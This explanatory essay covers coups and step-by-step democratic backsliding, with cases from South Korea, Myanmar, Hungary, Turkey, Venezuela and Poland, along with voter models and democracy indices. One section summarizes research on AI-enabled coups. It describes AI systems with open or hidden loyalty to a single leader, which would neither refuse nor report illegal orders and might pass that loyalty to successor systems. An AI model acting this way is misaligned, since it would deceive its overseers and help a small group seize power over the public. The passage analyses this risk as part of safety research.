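The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on December 4 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for drone flights into North Korea that he had hoped would give him a pretext for martial law. The Supreme Court has upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial in ex-PM Han's insurrection* (2026) reports that the court sent the case of his prime minister, Han Duck-soo,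 back for a new ruling, but agreed that Han's conduct after the declaration amounted to taking part in the insurrection. A ruling on the appeal over Yoon's life sentence is due on January 26, 2027. The acquittals and reduced sentences are some evidence that the courts are weighing each charge and not just punishing the losing side.

Singh's account helps explain the first night's events. Every soldier and official learned from the Assembly's vote, at the same time, that the martial law had lost its legal basis and that others now had grounds to disobey. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Some of this was luck, since a better-prepared attempt might have stopped the vote. The trial court found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts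 to limit the use of live ammunition and direct force.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. It detained the country's civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won the November election by a landslide, and claimed the vote was fraudulent.

People noticed the coup at once, and it was clear who was responsible. The army then tried to keep people from following events by cutting internet access and revoking the licences of independent news outlets. It also tried to obscure who was at fault. The election commission had rejected the fraud claims, so the army installed a new commission, which annulled the result.

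After Myanmar's 2021 coup, elected lawmakers who had escaped arrest formed a rival government, but they could not carry out its decisions in the capital. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and civil servants went on strike, which disrupted the state but did not end the army's control of it. No institution could enforce the law against the army, because the army commanded the police and the courts convicted its opponents. The civil war that followed has displaced more than three million people. In 2023 the army's election commission dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party, and the army's party won the elections held in stages in December 2025 and January 2026.

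Myanmar had little capacity to resist even before the coup. The 2008 constitution gave the army control of the ministry in charge of the police and a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block constitutional amendments. The army's power over enforcement therefore helped the coup succeed and was not just a result of it. But the coup also destroyed institutions such as an elected parliament, a legal opposition and a fairly free press. It was self-entrenching to that extent, and it fails the recoverability test because the main way left to reverse it is war.

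The coup in Myanmar also started at the top of the army. Singh finds that such coups succeed more often than those by junior soldiers. His theory suggests this is because senior commanders can make soldiers throughout the army expect each other to comply. Soldiers who opposed the coup had no vote like South Korea's to rally around.

### When democracy follows a coup

Some coups remove dictators, so a coup isn't always a harm in the sense used here. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups after 1991 led to competitive elections, while the vast majority before then installed durable rulers. They attribute the change largely to pressure from Western donors after the Cold War, since the countries most dependent on aid were the first to hold elections. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell also found that coups make democratization more likely,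 especially in countries that otherwise had little prospect of it.

*Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), by the political scientists George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright, is gloomier. It found that new dictatorships followed coups against dictatorships more often than democracies did, often with more repression. The two results are partly compatible, because coups can raise a low chance of democracy while still usually replacing one autocrat with another. Even if a junta holds an election, voters may not be able to remove it.

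Mass mobilization improves the odds of reversing a coup but doesn't guarantee it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 achieved their aims about 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Large, varied crowds are more likely to include people soldiers know or sympathize with, and campaigns are more likely to win when soldiers defect. In Portugal in 1974, crowds welcomed the officers who overthrew the dictatorship, and free elections followed within a year. In Sudan, protests led the army to remove President Omar al-Bashir in 2019, but two years later the generals ended the government they shared with civilians. Myanmar's protests were enormous, but too few soldiers changed sides for them to succeed.

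### Coups with fewer people

All these cases depended on human cooperation. Plotters need soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and workers to turn up, and any of these groups may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. A small group, or even one person, might then seize power in an established democracy.

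The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence. It identifies three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A government, army or AI company could replace staff with AI systems that put its leader's orders first. Human employees can refuse or report an illegal order, while these systems might do neither.
- **Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If that system helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
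- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could control capabilities far beyond anyone else's, leaving other people unable to detect or counter what they were doing.

The risks reinforce each other. Openly loyal systems inside a company could help create secretly loyal ones elsewhere. Exclusive access would make both kinds of loyalty easier to establish and harder for outsiders to detect.

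In the officer model, a machine built to obey has no conviction b and no fear c, so other people's expectations of it cannot make it hesitate. A fully automated force would have had no equivalent of South Korea's passive soldiers, and Myanmar's strikers would have had less leverage if AI could have done their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies and might stay in power indefinitely, which would be an extreme form of self-entrenching harm. This argument rests on scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind.

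### Objections to the argument

Armies may be slow to hand lethal force to machines, particularly when their own officers would lose authority. Forethought accepts that they will be cautious but expects military competition or a crisis to push them into deploying systems before adequate safeguards exist. It also argues that a coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because those other forces usually held back based on what they expected one another to do. A small automated force facing a large human army would still have a coordination problem, although it would have fewer people to persuade.

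If several companies have similar AI models, they might also use them to audit one another's systems, and no group would have an overwhelming advantage. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, and they oppose centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. But they expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and they think automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that rivals match leading models within months, but this weakens the concern only if a lead of a few months continues to mean a modest gap. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI improves once it does its own research.

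A would-be ruler would also depend on suppliers of models, chips, electricity and repairs, any of whom might refuse to help. Forethought considers it a real protection that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own, and it recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers. The protection fails if the supplier is plotting the coup, or if supposedly separate suppliers all used the same compromised model to design their products. Depending on suppliers also means that the power to stop a coup by refusing to help may belong to a few executives instead of many thousands of soldiers. Suppliers would have less of that power if robots could also run the factories and power stations.

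One could instead require military AI to obey the law rather than any one leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favor such a rule but point out that authorities may disagree about what is lawful during a constitutional crisis. South Korea's constitution, for example, gives the president the power to declare martial law, and a court took more than a year to convict Yoon of insurrection for how he used it. A military AI guarding the Assembly the night he declared it would have had to decide within minutes whether to let the lawmakers in.

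## Step-by-step dismantling of checks by elected leaders

South Korea's self-coup failed partly because everyone learned of it at the same moment. There is no such moment in executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders remove the checks on their power one law at a time. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) explains that its defining feature is that people vote on each change or a freely elected official lawfully decrees it, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate. Cruder methods have become less common. Bermeo counts five self-coups by elected leaders in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

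Legal scholars have concentrated on the tools these leaders use. *Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2013) describes leaders who amend or replace a constitution to make themselves hard to remove from office and to disable or pack the courts. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) also covers ordinary laws. Autocratic legalism is the combined use of election victories and legal change to remove the limits on a leader's power.

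Because each change is legal, and often resembles a rule in a respectable democracy, critics struggle to show what is wrong with it. Scheppele gives the example of electoral districts. American states may draw boundaries that favour one party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. German districts may be up to 15% larger or smaller than average, but Germany distributes seats in proportion to each party's national vote. A government that combined American boundaries with German variation in size, without the proportional seats, could steal an election, even though both rules work tolerably well in their own countries.

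A government that wants to rewrite the election law in its own favour has reason to first neutralise the court that could strike the law down. Governments in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and Poland all targeted the highest court early.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with 53% of the vote. Two thirds of parliament's single chamber could amend the constitution in one vote, so Fidesz could change any rule without another party's consent.

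Fidesz changed the procedure for nominating judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court, which had required several parties to agree on each nominee, so that it could nominate judges alone. When the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws, and later raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. Scheppele estimates that capturing the court took three years. In March 2013 parliament added to the constitution several measures that the court had rejected, and barred the court from reviewing the content of future amendments.

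Parliament lowered the retirement age for judges on the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which affected about one judge in ten. Because judges rose to leadership by seniority, nearly half of the lower-court presidencies came open, according to Scheppele. The head of a new judicial office, whom parliament had elected to a nine-year term, had wide powers over the replacements. The Constitutional Court rejected the lower retirement age in July 2012, and the European Court of Justice did the same that November, but by then other people held most of the posts.

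A new election law redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition parties unite behind the strongest candidate in each district. In 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats again, this time with about 45% of the vote. It was by far the largest party and would probably have won under the old rules too, but the new rules helped it keep the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

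Fidesz also prepared for a possible election loss. The constitution it passed in 2011, without any other party's support, put basic rules on subjects such as taxes and pensions into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. It created a budget council that can veto the state budget, and it let the president dissolve parliament if no budget passes by the end of March. Constitutional judges got twelve-year terms and the chief prosecutor a nine-year term. These rules and officials could remain in place after Fidesz left office and prevent a successor with an ordinary majority from governing as it had promised. With most of the media also under friendly control, Fidesz stayed in power until it lost the 2026 election.

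### Turkey from 2010

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had governed Turkey for almost eight years before it restructured the judiciary. In September 2010 voters approved 26 constitutional amendments as a single package. Most were uncontroversial, including one that allowed collective bargaining for civil servants. Others let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges and changed who sat on the council that appoints and disciplines judges.

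In December 2013 Turkish prosecutors opened a corruption investigation that reached the families of several ministers. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, former allies who had gained influence in the police and the courts, and reassigned the investigators. A law passed in early 2014 gave the justice minister more control over the judicial council. Bermeo reports that more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their positions within six months. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law, but its ruling did not undo the personnel changes already made. Prosecutors dropped the corruption cases.

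Soldiers in Turkey attempted a coup on July 15, 2016, and failed. The next day the judicial council suspended 2,745 judges. During two years of emergency rule the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, closed over 150 media outlets and replaced elected mayors in Kurdish areas with its own appointees. Police arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. In October 2016 the court ruled that it had no authority to review emergency decrees, although it had reviewed such decrees in the 1990s. The government could therefore dismiss people by name in a decree without any court examining whether the emergency justified it.

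Turkey held its next constitutional referendum in April 2017, under the same state of emergency. Voters approved the changes by 51% to 49%. The changes abolished the office of prime minister, let the president issue wide-ranging decrees and gave the president and parliament the power to choose the whole judicial council, so judges no longer elected any of its members.

Elections remained competitive. Ekrem İmamoğlu, of the largest opposition party, won the Istanbul mayoralty in 2019, won the rerun after the election board annulled the result, and won again in 2024. In March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled his degree, and presidential candidates must have one. Police detained him the next day on corruption charges, and on the day his party nominated him for president, a court jailed him to await trial. After fifteen years of changes to how judges get and keep their jobs, Turkey had no court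 that both sides trusted to decide whether the charges had merit.

### Venezuela from 1999

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 without a majority in Congress. He called for an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for one, but the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on the idea. Chávez designed the election rules, and his supporters won 95% of the assembly's seats with 60% of the vote, Scheppele reports. The assembly curbed Congress, began dismissing judges and abolished the senate. Voters ratified the new constitution with 72% of the vote.

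The new Supreme Tribunal still ruled against the government at times. In 2002 it refused to put officers on trial for that April's coup attempt, and in 2004 one of its chambers sided with the opposition over disputed signatures for a vote to recall Chávez. Parliament then raised the number of justices from 20 to 32 and allowed a simple majority to appoint them. By the end of 2004, Chávez's allies had filled the new seats.

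The full effect appeared eleven years later, after the opposition won two thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015, enough to replace senior officials and start constitutional reform. The outgoing parliament hurriedly appointed thirteen more justices to the tribunal, which then suspended several newly elected legislators over alleged fraud, removing the opposition's two-thirds majority. When parliament seated them anyway, the tribunal held it in contempt and declared its acts void. In 2016 electoral officials halted a drive to recall Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. A second constituent assembly, whose election the opposition had boycotted, took over lawmaking in 2017.

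Bermeo cited the Venezuelan opposition's 2015 election victory as evidence that voters could reverse backsliding while some electoral competition remained. Her point is fair in general and holds better for Ecuador, where President Rafael Correa announced that he would not run again. But Venezuela's government no longer depended on parliament, and a court it had packed years before could nullify the result.

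By July 2024 the government could disregard a presidential vote too. The tribunal had upheld a ban on the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, so Edmundo González ran instead. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed González winning by about two to one. The tribunal certified Maduro's victory, and he began a new term in January 2025. Venezuelans could still document the fraud in detail, but no institution would act on the evidence.

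### Poland from 2015 to 2023

Law and Justice (PiS) won a narrow majority in Poland's lower house in 2015 with just under 38% of the vote. It could pass ordinary laws, and the president came from its ranks, but it held far fewer than the two thirds of seats needed to amend the constitution.

PiS therefore could not use legislation to remove the Constitutional Tribunal as an obstacle. Before the election, the outgoing parliament had chosen five new judges, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after its term. Poland's president refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five others. The tribunal held that three of the original five were validly elected. PiS then passed a law that would have slowed the tribunal's work and required a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions. When the tribunal struck down that law in March 2016, the government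 refused to publish the ruling. The dispute ended that December, when the tribunal president's term expired and a judge acceptable to PiS took over.

Once its allies controlled the tribunal, PiS turned to the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. The constitution requires fifteen of the council's members to be judges, and until 2017 other judges elected them. The reshaped tribunal found fault with that procedure in June 2017, and a law passed that December let parliament elect them instead. The new council then nominated judges throughout the court system. In 2020 the tribunal also banned abortion in cases of severe fetal defects, a restriction that had stalled in parliament.

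PiS had taken over public broadcasting even earlier. A law that took effect in January 2016 let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio, and a new council with a PiS majority soon took over that power. The tribunal ruled just before its leadership changed that parliament could not bypass the constitutional broadcasting regulator in this way, but PiS left the new council in place.

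Some of the plans failed. Poland's president vetoed two of three bills on the courts after protests in July 2017, though he signed revised versions in December. A law that lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges took effect in July 2018. In October the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend it while the case was pending, and the judges went back to work. PiS lost its majority in the October 2023 election.

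### What the four cases have in common

| Country | How the leader could change the rules | How the highest court lost its independence | What the government could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Two-thirds majority in parliament | New nomination rules and extra seats, 2010 to 2013 | Rewrite the constitution with little risk of review |
| Turkey | Referendums | New appointments from 2010, arrests in 2016 | Rule by decree without review |
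| Venezuela | Constituent assembly | Twelve extra seats in 2004 | Void the acts of an opposition parliament |
| Poland | Ordinary majority | Disputed appointments and unpublished rulings, 2015 to 2016 | Choose the body that nominates judges |

Of the five steps of correction, enforcement was one that all four governments weakened early. People could still notice what was happening, discuss it and vote, but they no longer had an institution that could make the government obey a ruling it disliked.

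The sequences alone don't prove that each step caused the next, since a determined leader might have gone just as far in another order. The causal link is clearest in Venezuela, where the packed tribunal nullified the opposition's majority. It is weaker in Hungary, whose Constitutional Court still blocked a plan for compulsory voter registration in January 2013, more than a year after the new election law passed.

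The lack of a constitutional majority seems to have mattered in Poland. Fidesz could make almost anything constitutional, while PiS had to disregard a constitution it couldn't change. PiS's opponents could therefore point to specific breaches. PiS also never controlled the main private broadcaster or the largest cities, and it lost the upper house in 2019. But Fidesz had sixteen years in office and PiS only eight, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from PiS lacking a constitutional majority. The two retirement laws are easier to compare. The European court ruled against both, but in Poland it intervened within four months, before the government had permanently replaced the judges.

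### Why voters let it happen

Voters could have stopped most of these leaders early on, but often re-elected them. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, try to explain why people who will suffer from backsliding fail to react in time. In their model, which Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a government when someone better comes along. In each period the incumbent can take a step that raises the chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes. If the challenger in that period is worse than the incumbent, voters must choose between a better government now and a better chance of replacing it later.

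A simplified version with two terms and invented numbers shows the trade-off. Voters lose 1 for each term under a bad challenger, nothing under a good one, and L, a number between 0 and 1, under the incumbent. This term's challenger is bad, and next term's is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose the incumbent has just taken a step that gives a probability φ of surviving the next vote after losing it, although voters can still remove the incumbent today. If they don't, their expected loss over both terms is

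L + L × (1 + φ)/2.

If they do remove the incumbent, they lose 1 now and an expected 0.5 next term, or 1.5 in total. Removal is better for them only if

φ > 3/L − 3.

For a fairly unappealing incumbent, with L = 0.9, the threshold is one third. Voters will tolerate a modest step but punish a large one, and an incumbent who knows this has a reason to hold back. For a more appealing incumbent, with L = 0.5, the threshold is 3, which is impossible to reach because a probability cannot exceed 1. These voters would keep the incumbent even if the step made removal impossible, and by their own standards this would not be a mistake.

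The full model adds another route to backsliding. If voters will reject the incumbent regardless of behaviour, undermining elections is the only way to stay in office. Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe from backsliding when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters. Chávez in 1999 and Orbán in 2010 look like popular incumbents. Maduro after 2015, with the economy collapsing, looks more like an incumbent with nothing to gain from a fair vote. The model fits both kinds of case, although it wasn't built to predict which leaders would try to undermine democracy.

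Voters may even want to remove checks on a president. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) consider a country where a rich elite can sometimes bribe the president. Checks benefit the poor majority by stopping the president from taking public money. But they also make the president cheaper to bribe, because a president who can't take public money will accept a smaller bribe.

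Suppose a president's satisfaction from money equals the square root of the amount. A president who already takes 100 needs a bribe of 21 to raise his satisfaction from 10 to 11, while a president who takes nothing gets the same increase from a bribe of 1. Poor voters may therefore accept a president who steals but also redistributes over one who looks honest but ends up working for the rich. In the model, voters are more likely to remove checks when the elite is well organized and inequality is high.

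Acemoglu and colleagues apply this theory to Venezuela, and also to Ecuador and Bolivia, where 64% and 61% of voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president. Supporters of the changes often argued that an oligarchy controlled the legislature or benefited from the separation of powers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the more specific idea, that checks make presidents cheap to bribe, doesn't explicitly appear in the presidents' speeches. The theory also fits Hungary and Poland less well, since it concerns countries where institutions are weak and a rich elite can easily buy influence.

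### How much voters punish undemocratic behaviour

Surveys that ask people whether they support democracy are a poor guide to how they vote, because people can say yes without giving anything up. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, ran an experiment in which supporting democracy could mean giving up a preferred party or policy. A nationally representative sample of Americans chose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a state legislature. Each profile gave the candidate's party, positions on economic and social policy, and some personal details. In some pairs, one candidate also supported something undemocratic, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The experiment assigned these positions at random, so any drop in a candidate's support measures how much respondents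 punished the candidate for holding them.

On average, the undemocratic candidate lost about 11.7% of their vote share. The loss was only about 3.5% in pairings that resembled real elections, where the candidates belong to different parties and hold their parties' usual views. About 13% of respondents punished an undemocratic candidate of their own party when that meant voting for the other party's candidate. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views punished least. The Monkey Cage's *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care* (2018), an early account of the experiment, adds that the gap widened when the candidates took more extreme positions.

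Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. The night before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before and after the assault. Gianforte lost support in moderate precincts but not in strongly partisan ones.

A loss of 3.5% can still decide a close race, and the experiment tested one violation at a time. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, instead showed 4,234 Americans a series of violations by the same elected official. As the violations accumulated, a majority were willing to vote the official out, even when their party and policy preferences favored the official. That is more encouraging, but the experimenter told respondents about every violation, while voters outside a survey have to work out for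 themselves which laws belong to the series.

### Why oppositions divide and act late

Many of the changes are dull, and few people follow matters such as how a judicial council is elected. Bermeo points out that the judges and journalists most likely to protest are easy to dismiss as special interests. Backsliding also tends to happen where the opposition has just lost badly and is blaming itself. Haggard and Kaufman examined sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and also found that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

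*Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) traces much of the division to "regime uncertainty", or doubt about whether a government is pursuing policies one dislikes or threatening democracy itself. "Cautioners" see some violations but want to stick to ordinary opposition until the evidence is stronger. "Alarmists" think it will be too late by then, and favour extraordinary measures such as general strikes. "Strategic alarmists" share the alarm but mostly use normal politics, because they doubt the public would follow them.

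Turkey's 2010 referendum split people along these lines. Many liberals voted for the amendments under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", judging each one separately and finding more good than bad. Alarmists read the court amendments together with the AKP's earlier appointments and rhetoric, and some proposed a boycott or a general strike. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping to keep it on a democratic path.

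Venezuela's opposition acted too late at some points and escalated too early at others. Its parties ran uncoordinated candidates for the 1999 constituent assembly, as if it were a normal election. In 2002 and 2003 opponents turned to a coup, mass protests and a general strike. They boycotted the 2005 parliamentary election, which gave Chávez's supporters the whole legislature. They united effectively only for the 2015 election, after the tribunal had lost its independence. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* also finds that aggressive opposition tactics helped turn backsliding into breakdown in Venezuela and Turkey. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since oppositions may become aggressive because they see a breakdown coming. Still, the 2002 coup let Chávez present later purges as self-defence.

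Formal models suggest that this uncertainty is hard to remove. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, consider voters who can't tell a sincere reformer from a secret autocrat. In an earlier version that Grillo and colleagues review, both types may propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters can't tell them apart by their proposals. Opposition warnings don't settle the matter either. In a model by Michael Miller, the opposition gains office if people mobilize against the government, so it has an incentive to raise false alarms, and the public has reason to discount true ones.

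Grillo and Prato show in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* that a leader who threatens a norm and then partly backs down may gain support, because voters compare the outcome with what they had feared. The Polish president's 2017 vetoes could have had that effect, whether or not he planned the sequence, since protest faded and most of the changes passed five months later in revised form. But the vetoes were also a real success for the protesters.

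### The governments' defence

All four governments said they were returning power to the voters by removing unelected people who obstructed them. PiS described its opponents as "postcommunists" who still occupied the courts. Orbán argued Hungary was still living under an amended version of its 1949 communist constitution. Chávez said a corrupt elite had stolen the people's oil wealth, and the AKP said it was fighting a "deep state" of soldiers and judges.

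These complaints had some basis. Turkey's constitution dated from military rule, its army had forced out elected governments, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning the AKP, which had won 47% of the vote the year before. In Poland, the previous parliament had tried to fill two tribunal seats too early. Bermeo concedes that the targets of aggrandizement are often not fully democratic. In *Populist Constitutions*, Landau argues that constitutional change by populists can correct problems in stagnant democracies but can also help leaders consolidate power. Somer and McCoy warn that an opposition busy defending the old institutions tends to overlook how badly they need reform.

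If these governments removed the old checks to let majorities govern, as they claim, the new rules should help the next majority as much as the present one. Hungary's rules don't meet this standard, because judges chosen by Fidesz serve twelve-year terms and changes to tax and pension rules need a two-thirds majority. These rules obstruct later majorities in the same way that Fidesz complained unelected bodies had obstructed it. Venezuela is a clearer case, because the government's appointed tribunal overruled a parliament that voters had elected by a landslide.

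Poland's government had a better argument on the judicial council, since Spain's parliament also elects its council's members. But Spain requires a three-fifths majority, which normally forces the large parties to agree, while PiS's law let the ruling party elect the members alone if the parties didn't agree. Refusing to publish a court's rulings is harder to defend as democratic reform, because voters had never approved a constitution that lets the government decide which rulings take effect.

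The defence of dismantling checks step by step was most convincing at first in Turkey. The European Commission called the 2010 constitutional amendments a step in the right direction, and even a cautious voter had reasonable grounds to support them. By 2025, however, the government had spent years replacing elected mayors with appointees, and the elected mayor of Istanbul, the country's largest city, was in jail.

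## Measuring a society's capacity to correct itself

Turkish voters disagreed in 2010 partly because nobody could say how much the government had already damaged the checks on its power. Several organizations now publish yearly scores that might settle such disagreements. Most scores measure how free or lawful a country currently is, which is related to its capacity to correct itself but is not the same thing.

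### How the indices work

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has the largest dataset. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to it, according to *Democracy Report 2026* by Nord, Altman and colleagues. The experts answer questions such as whether parliament would investigate the government for breaking the law, usually on a scale from 0 to 4.

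A strict expert's 2 may mean the same as a lenient expert's 3, so V-Dem does not simply average the answers. Its statistical model assumes that each country has a true position on the question, and that each expert sees that position with some error and turns it into a number using personal cut-off points. The model estimates the positions, the cut-offs and each expert's reliability together, and gives a margin of error. To make experts' standards comparable, V-Dem asks some of them to rate several countries, or invented countries described in short texts.

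V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) explains that this index judges democracy by the limits on government, but also takes elections into account. If E is the score for electoral democracy and C is the score for checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law, the liberal democracy score is

L = 0.25E^1.585 + 0.25C + 0.5(E^1.585 × C).

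For Hungary in 2025, E was 0.42 and C was 0.67, so the score was 0.06 + 0.17 + 0.08, or about 0.32 if the terms are added before rounding. Because of the last term, the same drop in C lowers the score three times as much in a country with perfect elections as in a country with none.

Freedom House, an American advocacy and research organization, scores countries through discussion instead of a statistical model. Outside analysts assess each country, advisers and regional specialists vet their conclusions, and all of them reach a consensus with the organization's staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Each country gets 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties.

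Reporters Without Borders bases its World Press Freedom Index on a count of abuses against journalists and news outlets and a questionnaire for press freedom specialists. The index covers politics, law, economics, social pressures and safety. For its Rule of Law Index, the World Justice Project surveys lawyers and other specialists but also, unusually, ordinary households. Its topics include corruption, open government, regulatory enforcement and the courts.

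### What the indices cover

| Step of correction | Closest measures | What they mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Press freedom index; V-Dem on censorship and media bias | Harms that journalists are free to report but never find |
| Attribute | V-Dem on academic freedom and parliamentary investigations | Whether anyone establishes the cause |
| Decide | V-Dem and Freedom House on elections and parties | Whether the decision addresses the harm |
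| Act | Rule of law index on regulatory enforcement; V-Dem on impartial administration | Whether officials have the skills and alternatives they need |
| Enforce | V-Dem on obedience to courts; rule of law index on the justice system | How many rulings go against the government, and how long compliance takes |

None of the four indices measures attribution well. Free universities and an active parliament help people trace causes, but they can't do much if a company holds the evidence. In the Cruise accident, investigators needed the company's video. A country could score near the top of every index and still take decades to find out that a common chemical was making people ill.

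Even the indices that match a society's capacity to correct itself well measure only part of it, because they concentrate on political freedom and the conduct of the state. A food regulator that quietly favors the food industry, for example, may barely affect a country's democracy score.

### The 2026 findings

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more democratic. About 74% of people live in autocracies. Weighted by population, the world's average liberal democracy score is back to its 1978 level. The United States' score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, mainly because Congress stopped holding the president to account and media freedom declined. V-Dem no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy.

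Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports a twentieth consecutive year of global decline, with 54 countries losing points and 35 gaining. But 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 stayed Free throughout those two decades. The United States' score fell only three points for 2025, to 81 out of 100. V-Dem and Freedom House both show a US decline, but V-Dem's is about six times as large relative to its scale. This is probably partly because V-Dem's formula gives heavy weight to checks on the executive, while Freedom House spreads its points over many rights that changed less.

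Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, argue in a commentary at the back of the same *Democracy Report* that it overstates the global decline of democracy, though they defend its data. Weighting by population makes the trend depend heavily on India and the United States. If every country counts equally, the average liberal democracy score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The four also point out that the boundaries between categories such as "electoral democracy" and "electoral autocracy" are arbitrary.

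### Four countries in one series

Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela had very different scores in V-Dem's 2025 data.

| Country | Liberal democracy | Electoral democracy | Checks, liberties and rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hungary | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Turkey | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Venezuela | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Hungary had fallen 0.45 points since 2009, the most of any country still in decline. Its score of 0.67 for checks, liberties and the rule of law looks surprisingly high for a country whose ruling party had chosen the constitutional judges. The component also covers personal liberties and equality before the law, so a country can score fairly well even when its highest court rarely stops the government.

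Poland's score fell faster than Hungary's. FREE Policy Briefs, using an older release of the data, finds that Hungary lost 0.28 points between 2009 and 2018 and Poland 0.27, although Orbán had governed for eight of those years and PiS for only about three. Poland has since been recovering. Turkey took about a decade to lose as much as Hungary lost in a little over four years. V-Dem now treats Turkey's decline as finished because the country has settled into stable autocracy. A flat line can therefore mean that a government has stopped attacking the checks on its power or that few are left to attack. Venezuela's score is so close to zero that the index can barely register further damage.

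### Whether the index gives early warning

The index seems to have reflected Hungary's decline promptly. Hungary's score first fell in 2010, the year Fidesz took office and changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges. EPICENTER's *Autocracy Playbook* (2026) gives a score of 0.77 for 2009. A compilation by Johan Norberg of the Cato Institute, described in Hvylya's *Cato study maps how Hungary dropped to last place*, gives 0.65 for 2010. If the two figures come from comparable releases, about a quarter of Hungary's fall came in the first year, well before Fidesz had captured the court.

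Nobody in 2010 could have consulted V-Dem's scores for Hungary, because its annual reports began in 2017. Its experts rated Hungary's first changes after seeing some of what followed, and may have judged them more harshly as a result. V-Dem also recalculates all past scores every year, so the score for 2010 is a current estimate, not a record of what observers thought at the time.

V-Dem's method for identifying declines is deliberately slow. A country counts as autocratizing, or becoming less democratic, only when small yearly losses add up to more than 0.1 on the electoral index. V-Dem then backdates the start of the decline. Its 2026 report was the first to identify Croatia as autocratizing, but dated the start to 2012. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

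Elections add another delay, because experts rate their quality only in election years. Hungary passed its new election law in 2011 and first used it in a parliamentary election in 2014. Electoral scores can stay steady until a vote takes place, even if the government has already arranged to win it. The US score for 2025 still uses ratings of the 2024 election.

Freedom House was already rating Hungary when Fidesz took office in 2010, but did not downgrade it from Free to Partly Free until its scores for 2018. By then, Fidesz had won two more elections.

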